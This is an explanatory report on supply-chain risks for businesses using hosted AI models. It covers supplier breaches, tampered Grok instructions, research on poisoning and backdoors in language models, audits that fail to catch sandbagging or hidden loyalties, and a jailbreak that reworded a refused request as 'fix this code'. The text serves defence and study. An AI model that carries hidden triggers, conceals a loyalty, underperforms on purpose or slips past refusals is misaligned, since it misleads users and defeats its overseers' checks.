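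Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks as soon as it learned of the theft. It could do this without Fireworks' help because it owned the storage, an advantage over Notion's arrangement, in which the supplier stored the chats. The drivers had to wait longer, since Uber filed its notices with the states on November 10, a month after it learned of the theft. Uber had found no misuse of the data by then and offered the drivers free credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

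### From a storage key to a tampered extension at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It used Fireworks for training as well as for inference, and had given it a key to a storage area containing records of the agent's past sessions. The key was read-only, so whoever held it could look at the records but not alter or delete them. That is normally good practice, and here it was not enough. Cursor's investigation, published on November 13 according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026), found a chain of thefts:

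1. The attacker stole the key from Fireworks and read the session records, most of which dated from 2025.
2. Some records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used them to enter more of Cursor's systems.
3. The data in those systems included yet another credential, for the servers behind Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the editor.
4. On October 29, the attacker replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension there with a malicious copy.

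The copy was available for about 11 hours. Cursor's first account, *Security notice*, put the number of affected users at 5,000 at most. The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up permanent remote access. That attempt would have failed on most machines, because the malicious code had errors and needed administrator rights. The attacker therefore probably gained control of far fewer than 5,000 machines.

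Cursor said the stolen data contained session records from fewer than 0.05% of users and that fewer than 0.01% of customers lost API credentials, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). But a small leak can lead to a much larger one if the leaked data contains keys. Developers who had never heard of Fireworks and whose sessions were not in the stolen data could still have installed the malicious extension. The extension had Anthropic's name on it, although Anthropic had not written it and Cursor found no evidence that Anthropic's official version was affected.

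Cursor removed the extension as soon as it detected it, then shut down the marketplace, checked the other extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It also had a hosting company take the attacker's server offline. Uninstalling the extension could leave the attacker's other files running, so Cursor provided cleanup programs and told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, working from a different computer. Cursor did not mention Fireworks in this first notice, and anyone who wanted to know whether their own suppliers had the same weakness had to wait another two weeks to learn the cause.

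### When the gateway library is malicious

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway library that customers install in their own software. On March 24, 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM. Installing one exposed provider keys and other secrets on the machine.

A gateway is an attractive target because it needs a key for each provider it connects to. Suppose the insurer uses OpenAI's model to sort letters and keeps Anthropic's and Google's as fallbacks. An attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all three keys, rather than the one they would get from an application that uses only OpenAI. The insurer added the gateway to depend less on any single provider, but this put all its keys in one place. A library also runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. If that program can read the claims database or the insurer's cloud storage, malicious code in the library can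 usually read the passwords for them too.

Published figures disagree on how long the malicious releases were available, and they show only when a customer could have downloaded one. To find out whether it did, the customer should check the installed versions on its servers and developers' computers, the logs of its automated builds, and stored copies of its software. A copy built that day could reinstall the malicious release weeks after it had disappeared from the public site. If the records are missing, the safe course is to assume the longest published figure is correct and replace every key the gateway could have read.

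In one way, this kind of compromise is easier to handle than the Fireworks breach. The malicious code ran on the customer's own machines, so the evidence is there too, and the customer can investigate and rebuild those machines much as it would after any other break-in. But even after the customer removes the library, the stolen keys keep working from anywhere until somebody revokes them.

### Revoking keys and cutting connections

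A customer revokes a key by telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. In ordinary maintenance, the customer installs a new key everywhere before revoking the old one, so that nothing stops working. After a theft, the customer may have to revoke the stolen key first and accept an outage, especially if the key gives access to personal data.

A supplier cannot do all of this for its customers. Fireworks revoked its affected credentials and removed excess permissions, but a customer's key to a third company's service keeps working until the customer or that company cancels it. The insurer could prepare by listing what each supplier holds and who can switch it off:

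| What the supplier holds | What a thief could do with it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's API key, stored in a rented gateway | Use models at the insurer's expense | The insurer, in its account with the provider |
| A key to the insurer's letter storage | Read every letter the key allows | The insurer, in its own cloud account |
| Test letters uploaded to an inference host | Read them | The insurer can delete them, but not any copies the host has kept |
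| Prompts and answers in the host's logs | Read recent letters | Only the host |

The list also has to cover passwords and keys in the stolen data. At Cursor, canceling Fireworks' key would have ended the attacker's access to the storage area, but not to the other systems whose credentials the attacker had already found there. A customer that learns of a theft should therefore search its own copy of the data for passwords and keys and revoke any it finds. Removing them before sending data to a supplier is easier, and software can find many of them because keys often have a recognizable format.

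A spending limit reduces the damage a stolen provider key can do before anyone notices the theft. At GPT-6 Luna's September 2026 prices, sorting 2,000 letters a day costs the insurer about 20 cents if the model doesn't reason first. If the provider allows a hard limit of $5 a day, the insurer has room for 25 times its normal use, and a thief could run up $5 a day instead of the $100,000 that Mandiant has seen. An email warning would be less effective because the charges can grow very large within hours. Once the thief had used up the limit, the insurer's own sorting would stop too, which would alert someone to the problem.

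Disconnecting the supplier itself is more disruptive. Notion switched off Insights and stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks. Customers that stayed also lost some functions because, 杨 reported, Fireworks temporarily closed its self-service tools for uploading and downloading datasets. A customer that had kept no list of its datasets could no longer use those tools to download them and check their contents.

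Sometimes a gateway makes the decision for its customers, as OpenRouter did in November 2026 when it removed three inference hosts. A gateway can stop sending requests to a host for everyone at once, which is quicker than waiting for each customer to act. But removing a host does not delete anything it has already stored or revoke keys that customers gave it directly. Requests then go to another host, so the insurer should rerun its regression set even if the model's name is the same.

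### Giving suppliers less to lose

A thief who breaks into a supplier can take only the data that the supplier can reach. If the insurer gives its inference host a key to three years of letters, a thief with that key can read about 2.2 million of them. If the key opens only a folder that the insurer empties every week, the thief can get at most 14,000 at one time. The host can sort new letters equally well either way. The insurer can also remove policyholders' dates of birth and bank details from the letters, because a model can usually decide whether a letter is a complaint without them.

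Customers can also restrict a supplier's keys so that each one expires after a few days, works only from the supplier's network, or opens one folder instead of a whole storage account. Each restriction takes some work to maintain, and an expired key can break a product on a weekend, so it is probably best to start with the keys that open personal data.

The list of suppliers should include companies that never process a prompt. In November 2025, an attacker copied data about some users of OpenAI's API from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website where customers manage their API accounts. OpenAI (2025) stated that the attacker got no chats, API requests or keys. The breach was much less serious than the one at Fireworks, but it affected customers who had bought directly from OpenAI and may have thought they were dealing with only one company.

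## Could the model itself be tampered with, and would a customer know?

The intruders at Fireworks copied data, which security teams call a loss of confidentiality. The company reported no effect on its main inference product. In a loss of integrity, somebody changes a system without permission, which for a model means deliberately altering its answers. A tampered version of the insurer's model might still answer every letter with a single, valid word but file all those from one law firm under general inquiries, where nobody looks until a legal deadline has passed.

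The table lists the ways to do this, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Publicly confirmed at a major provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The ability to publish text where the provider will collect it | No |
| Instructions | Permission to edit the system prompt | Yes, by employees of xAI in 2025 |
| Serving code | The ability to install software on the provider's servers | No, although accidental faults have altered answers |
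| Weights | The ability to replace the model files, and usually to retrain the model first | No |

As of early December 2026, no provider has publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a hidden behavior in a major commercial model through its training data, serving code or weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because hidden behaviors are hard to find.

### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered instructions. xAI blamed employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

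In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). In a post that Willison quotes, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone. He added that xAI deliberately let users see Grok's instructions.

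The May incident was more conspicuous. People who asked Grok about unrelated subjects, such as business software, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, and users and journalists shared screenshots. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. According to xAI, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. The modification directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or publish the altered text. Grok's output attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no inside knowledge of who edited its prompt.

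xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an error, saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that it noticed the bad replies the next morning and tested the instructions piece by piece to find the ones responsible. If the round-the-clock team existed by then, it did not catch the fault overnight. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025)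 reports that xAI also thanked X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem.

xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt. But the published prompts had already proved unreliable. Willison found that the instruction about political correctness appeared nowhere in their history. Before xAI explained the incident, he had suspected a different instruction, one that was in the published version. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it installs a new prompt.

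Another programmer, Ian Bicking, doubted that the prompt was the whole explanation, since a similar edit would not make other companies' models praise Hitler. If he is right, the model's safety training was already weak and the update only exposed it.

Both of xAI's statements concern the Grok bot on X, and the company said the July fault was independent of the underlying language model. Customers who used Grok through the API with their own system prompts were therefore probably unaffected. But a provider can also add hidden instructions to API requests, and statistical tests for changes in a model's output can sometimes detect them.

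### Tampering with code and weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker can hide malicious code in a library or a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defense, and Microsoft uses them to scan prominent models in its catalog. Malicious serving code could also change a model's answers without changing its weights, as the compiler bug at Anthropic did by accident. The customer of a hosted model cannot scan the provider's servers for such code.

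Altered weights contain no program for a malware scanner to find. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to behave normally until a particular word, phrase or situation, called the trigger, appears, and then to do something else. An inference host is in a good position to install a backdoor in an open-weight model because it holds its own copy of the files. An outsider might do the same by poisoning the training data, which means adding documents or examples that teach the model the hidden behavior.

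### How much poisoned data does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The backdoor did not work with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about one token in 620,000 of their training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

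The planted behavior was to write gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure but not much use to most attackers. The researchers did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behavior and included the training that follows pretraining. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. When a trigger made of ordinary text was present, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%.

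That result took about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that produced gibberish. With only 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. This figure is not directly comparable with the 92.7%, because it comes from a single run with a rarer trigger that had succeeded on only about 10% of prompts even with the full amount of poison. It seems that a few hundred documents can plant something in a model, but nobody has shown that so few can plant a dangerous action that survives to the finished product. Hu and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with size, but their largest model is far smaller than commercial ones.

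Experiments have given mixed results on whether later training removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training (which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers) disabled it in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors at an earlier stage, in the original training text, and the same kind of training had almost no effect on them.

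Further training on clean data can strengthen a backdoor that a model already has. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a tendency to contact an outside server in an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, and in a laboratory copy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The models initially did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. The researchers then trained them on clean data with ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns high scores. The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kind of prompts used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones. A provider that tested the models only before this stage would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

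Reinforcement learning did not amplify the habit when the researchers planted it more weakly. They also tried to make the models recommend a particular brand of 3D printer. This worked on Qwen, but Claude identified the planted text as advertising and refused to repeat it.

### How well can defenders find a backdoor?

A regression set is almost useless for detecting this kind of tampering because it measures normal behavior. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. If a trigger appeared in one of every 100,000 letters to the insurer, at 2,000 letters a day it would arrive about once every 50 days, and it would probably not be among the 1,000 test letters.

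Auditors who only send prompts and read replies do badly even when they are looking for a hidden behavior. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. With those users, the models did so about 70% of the time. Five fixed sets of test prompts never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favored, but not what kind of user to imitate, the best result was five replies out of 30 (17%). An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did better, but it became less precise as the poisoned share fell, and normally only the company that trained the model has that data.

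Reading transcripts is not an easy substitute. When Lai and colleagues had an AI auditor check a sample of training transcripts for suspicious behavior, only one of its 22 alarms was correct.

Defenders with the model files have better tools. Microsoft built a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to leak fragments of the data used to poison them. The scanner collects these fragments, tries them as possible triggers, and looks for unusual effects inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner works less well if the hidden behavior varies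 from one reply to the next.

It may also fail when a model does not leak its poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of leakage in a backdoored model of their own. They instead trained a second model, believed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. The second model never learns the hidden behavior, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the results ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 for eight backdoors, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A person still has to read the top-ranked groups and work out what they mean.

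Anyone can run these tools on an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider to run them. A customer can still limit what a backdoor could do, and Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. The insurer's sorting model can only return a category, so the most harm it can do is missort letters. A coding agent with access to the insurer's servers could do far more damage.

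### Signed files, attestation and audits

A developer can sign its model files. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the files. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the developer signed, but not that they were clean at the time. For example, the attackers who tampered with SolarWinds' build process got their malicious code signed as part of a genuine update.

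In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free tool for signing models, and Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalog. Signatures help the insurer if it downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself. If it rents the model from an inference host, a signature on the published files does not show which files the host has loaded. A customer of a closed model never receives any files to check.

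Hardware attestation is meant to fill that gap. It requires processors that can keep a program's memory hidden from the company operating the server:

1. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. That software computes a hash of the model's weights.
2. The processor signs a report containing the hashes, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
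3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. The customer encrypts its request so that only the attested software can read it.

This can prove that a particular model is running with particular code, including any hidden prompt built into that code. The customer must know which hashes to expect. For an open-weight model, the customer can compute the weights' hash itself. A closed provider could publish a hash without revealing the weights, and customers could then confirm that a pinned model had not changed. But every legitimate change to the serving code would produce a new hash, so customers would need a public list of approved versions. A backdoored model would still pass the check if its hash was on the list.

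The loss of speed is often only a few percent for large models, and the engineering work is probably the greater burden. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent machines that support attestation, and customers can run open-weight models on them. Smaller hosts such as Tinfoil and Phala sell attested access to such models, and Apple uses a similar design for the servers behind its own AI features. The model names and fingerprints that customers get from the ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic APIs are not attestations, because customers must take the provider's word for them. Attestation reports can also be forged. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to steal keys and forge reports. It requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest host would have.

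An outside audit can cover the provider's procedures or the model's behavior. Large providers commonly pay for a SOC 2 report, in which accountants check whether a company follows its own security controls, and customers can usually read it under a confidentiality agreement. A customer should look for the controls on who can change prompts, code and weights, since somebody got around xAI's review process in May 2025. The customer has to do little more than read the report, but a SOC 2 audit does not include checking the model for backdoors.

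Auditing a model's behavior takes specialists, time and deep access that only the provider can grant. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, test some leading models, but neither certifies that a model has no hidden behavior. In a 2025 exercise described in *AuditBench* (2026), three of four teams found an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. In another exercise, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this exercise gives no reliable detection rate, since it involved ten models and one auditing team. Even a thorough audit covers only the version the auditors examined, and without attestation the customer cannot confirm that that version is answering its requests.

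## What happens when access to a model is cut off?

Providers usually announce a model's retirement weeks or months ahead. But customers lost access without notice twice in 2026. In June the US government ordered a suspension, and in September three large AI services had overlapping outages.

### The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a directive under US export controls, which restrict giving sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time,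 so it shut off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the market research company Forrester, cites the security expert Katie Moussouris's explanation that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but accepted the request "fix this code", and that the rest of the process took several manual steps.

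Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its tests, older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It argued that no provider can prevent all jailbreaks, so a rule requiring recalls over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's case is hard to assess because, by Anthropic's account, the government presented its evidence only verbally.

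Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that by June 15 roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders had called for the ban to be reversed. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the group included more than 100 organizations, federal agencies among them. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown, with a stricter classifier. It was to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later.

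### Why the suspension did little damage

GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the order and apologized to users. Copilot users could still choose other Claude models, including Opus 4.8. Forrester thought businesses were unlikely to be substantially affected, because most had tested Fable 5 but not yet built it into their products. A customer that had switched on launch day could go back to the model it had used the week before.

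A suspension a year after launch would probably have done more harm. By then customers would have adapted their prompts to the new model, and Anthropic might have retired the old one.

American customers with foreign staff also had a legal problem. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export (a "deemed export"). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advised customers to find every tool that could call the two models, including tools that adopt the latest model automatically, and to check whether a cloud platform or other vendor might still be routing requests to them. It also suggested recording when access ended and which model took over.

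Forrester pointed out that Anthropic would not have needed to suspend everybody if it and its customers could have shown that they were keeping foreign nationals out. If providers start to verify nationality, a similar order could cut off everyone except American users. The notice periods in providers' retirement policies would be little help, since the law may forbid a provider to warn its customers.

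### Three services fail on September 3, 2026

The September failures were much shorter. The table gives times in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. The times come mainly from the companies' status pages, including copies that the monitoring service Pulsetic kept in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

| Service | First status entry or listed start | What happened in between | End |
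|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | Cause identified by 13:41; only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still affected at 15:25 | 16:16 |
| Grok | 13:30 | Failures on the website, apps, API and X | About 17:05 |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:58 | Mitigation in place by 15:50 | 16:55 |

OpenAI told reporters that a routing error began at about 14:43 and that it put a fix in place at about 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI's status page then recorded more errors. Some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident on Google's status pages.

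Nobody has established a shared cause. SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents capacity from the same group for $1.25 billion a month, under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026). Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other, so a link between those two failures is plausible. But Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue", and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that the company had not said whether Memphis was involved.

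OpenAI's failure is harder to connect with the other two. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some people on X guessed that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would fit the later start of ChatGPT's outage, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

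It may also have been a coincidence. OpenAI listed 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. At those rates, the chance of at least one starting in any three-hour period is between 7% and 14%, although few would have attracted as much attention as this one.

The German technology writer Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that switching to a second provider, the usual answer to an outage, did not work that morning. This was true for much of the morning for programmers who tried to move from Claude Code to Codex, but it is less clear for API customers. Notebookcheck counted 15 ChatGPT components and four Codex components in OpenAI's incident and did not mention the API, so software that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API at 13:26 may have run normally all morning. However, Duke University's *AI*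 (2026), a notice to its staff and students, warned that other applications relying on OpenAI's models might be disrupted.

Duke added Claude to that notice at 15:29 UTC, two hours after Anthropic's first entry. Status pages can also be late. Notebookcheck found that user reports on the outage tracker Downdetector rose before the official entries appeared. A customer's own count of failed requests is probably the quickest signal.

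### Two providers with one weak point

An outage six weeks earlier had a documented cause outside the AI company. OpenAI (2026) reported that on July 23, an infrastructure provider's system extended routine network maintenance to more devices than intended, which removed the routes carrying traffic in and out of one region. After the network recovered, the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service) blocked traffic in other regions. ChatGPT, Codex and the API had problems for almost seven hours. Any other AI company with servers in the first region could have lost service too.

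A calculation shows how much such a cause matters. Suppose a customer has two providers, each available 99.5% of the time, the figure Notebookcheck found for the Claude API over 90 days. Each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now let *d* be the share of time each provider is down, and *s* the fraction of that downtime that comes from a cause affecting both. The share of time when both are down is approximately

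*sd* + ((1 − *s*)*d*)²

The first term is the shared outages, and the second is the chance overlap of the rest.

| Fraction of downtime with a shared cause | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 20% | 8.9 hours |
| All | 44 hours |

If a fifth of the downtime is shared, the customer loses access to both providers for about 40 times as long as it would if their outages were independent. A second provider is still well worth having because it cuts downtime from 44 hours a year to about nine, but the customer should not promise its own users the 99.9975% availability calculated for independent outages.

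The customer can't easily determine *s*, because providers don't fully disclose which data centers and networks they use. Charlie Dai, a Forrester analyst quoted by ITPro, said that without a clear cause for overlapping failures, businesses cannot accurately judge how likely such failures are to happen again. A customer can ask each provider which clouds and regions serve its requests, though the answer may change.

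The insurer has more control over the weak points on its own side. If it reaches both providers through one rented gateway, a gateway failure cuts off both. So does a failure of its internet connection or of the cloud that runs its own software.

### What a fallback has to do

The insurer may not need another model for a short outage. It sorts about 2,000 letters a day, so in an eight-hour working day a three-hour outage delays about 750 of them. The software can queue those letters and send them to the model when it is available again. Cornelißen similarly said that a company should first ask which tasks stop without the model and which merely become unpleasant. A chat service for policyholders can't wait three hours. The insurer also couldn't hold 38,000 letters for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, since some of them have legal deadlines.

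Which fallback works depends on why the first model is gone. A customer that had built its product on Fable 5 would have had these options:

| Fallback | During the June suspension | During the September 3 Claude outage |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 from Anthropic | Available | Failing, and among the last models to recover |
| Fable 5 through a cloud platform | Also suspended | Possibly available, if the platform used other servers |
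| A model from another provider | Available | Available if that provider was working |
| An open-weight model on its own machines | Available | Available |

An older model from the same provider is the easiest substitute because it usually needs the fewest changes, but it depends on the same account, network and servers. Some American orders would not apply to a foreign provider. But Forrester called a complete move to a non-US model "wrong" because that model would be subject to its own export rules and political risks. Forrester recommended providers in other regions only as a backup or complement.

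The insurer should also test and adjust the prompt for the fallback model well in advance, as it would for a replacement model. Small incompatibilities, such as a temperature setting that the fallback model rejects, can prevent the switch. Other differences are tolerable if people know about them. If the fallback model labels 3% more letters as complaints, the insurer should tell the complaints department before the extra letters arrive.

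It is easy to overlook rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute. A little-used account may have a low limit, and during a large outage many other customers will be switching at the same time. The insurer needs a limit high enough for its normal letters plus the backlog, and may have to arrange this beforehand. Cost is less of a concern, since a day's letters would cost about $4 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 at September prices, compared with 20 cents on GPT-6 Luna.

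The second provider must also be allowed to receive the data. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their policies, promises to clients, data-handling limits and industry rules before rerouting work. Anthropic, for example, required Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. GitHub noted that the other Claude models it offered had no such requirement. A company that had promised clients that their data would not be retained could not have used Fable 5 as a fallback without breaking that promise. Data-handling contracts take weeks to negotiate, which is one reason some financial regulators require exit plans in advance.

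Finally, staff have to be able to switch quickly. Cornelißen recommends keeping the provider's address in a configuration setting, where staff can change it in minutes, instead of in the program's code, where the change could take half a day. The insurer could also send 1% of its letters to the fallback every day. Those twenty letters would cost about four cents on Sonnet 5.5, and staff would find out about an expired key or a changed model before an emergency.

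### A model on the customer's own machine

An open-weight model that runs on the customer's own hardware is the most independent fallback. No provider can retire or change it, and it keeps working when the internet connection fails. The customer also doesn't have to send letters to another company. A government could still forbid the model's use, but could not have it switched off remotely.

Such models no longer need a data center. Notebookcheck mentioned Meta's free Muse Glimmer, which runs on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. If one card took five seconds per letter, it could sort a day's 2,000 letters in under three hours. Cornelißen argues that everyday work such as summaries and code completion requires a much less capable model than the strongest one. Such a model can probably sort letters into six categories too, but only a test on the regression set can confirm that.

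The main drawback is that these small models do not match the quality of the large hosted ones, as Notebookcheck acknowledges. Suppose GPT-6 Luna sorts 96.5% of letters correctly and the local model 93%. The local model would missort 70 more letters a day, or 1,330 more over 19 days. The insurer would do better to wait out an outage of a few hours. During a longer one, it could have staff check the riskiest categories, such as legal threats. A small local model may not be much use to a programmer who gives an agent long and difficult tasks.

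Local models don't save money for every customer, although Forrester gave lower cost as one reason to explore them. The insurer pays about $75 a year for GPT-6 Luna, while a computer with a suitable graphics card probably costs a few thousand dollars, and somebody has to test it and install security updates. As a backup, the computer would sit idle nearly all the time. That may be worthwhile for a hospital or bank whose service must never stop. The insurer's letters can wait a few hours, so it should probably start with a second hosted provider and add a local model only if it already has suitable hardware or has letters it cannot send to anyone else.

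## What do SolarWinds and CrowdStrike teach about trusting a supplier's updates?

An organization that runs software on its own machines still has to trust the company that supplies its updates. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds downloaded an update in which spies had hidden a back door. In 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in little over an hour. The attack and the accident both reached customers through the supplier's normal update channel. Neither involved a hosted model, so only some of the lessons carry over.

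### A valid signature on a malicious update

SolarWinds' main product, Orion, monitors the servers and other equipment on a customer's network and often stores passwords for them. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, intruders were in the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested inserting code into Orion. The company never established how they got in. The intruders then added a back door, which investigators named SUNBURST, to Orion versions released between March and June 2020. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

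The SolarWinds attackers tampered with the build process, which turns source code (the text that programmers write and review) into a finished program. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, a summary by the open-source industry group CNCF TAG Security, describes how malware on a build machine watched for the build tool to start. The malware then inserted the back door into the program, and SolarWinds signed the result as usual. Because the stored source code was unchanged, programmers would have found nothing wrong by rereading it, and customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

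SolarWinds' new chief executive told the Senate that code signing had proved inadequate (Ramakrishna, 2021, *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*). The company now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results, so an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way to go undetected.

Testing the update before deploying it would probably not have helped customers either. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) found that SUNBURST did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days, then ran only on machines that belonged to an organization's Windows network and had none of the security tools on a built-in list. It disguised its messages as Orion's ordinary usage reports. A customer who tested the update for a week on an isolated computer would have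 seen nothing unusual. Similarly, a regression set misses a model's backdoor if none of the test inputs contain the trigger.

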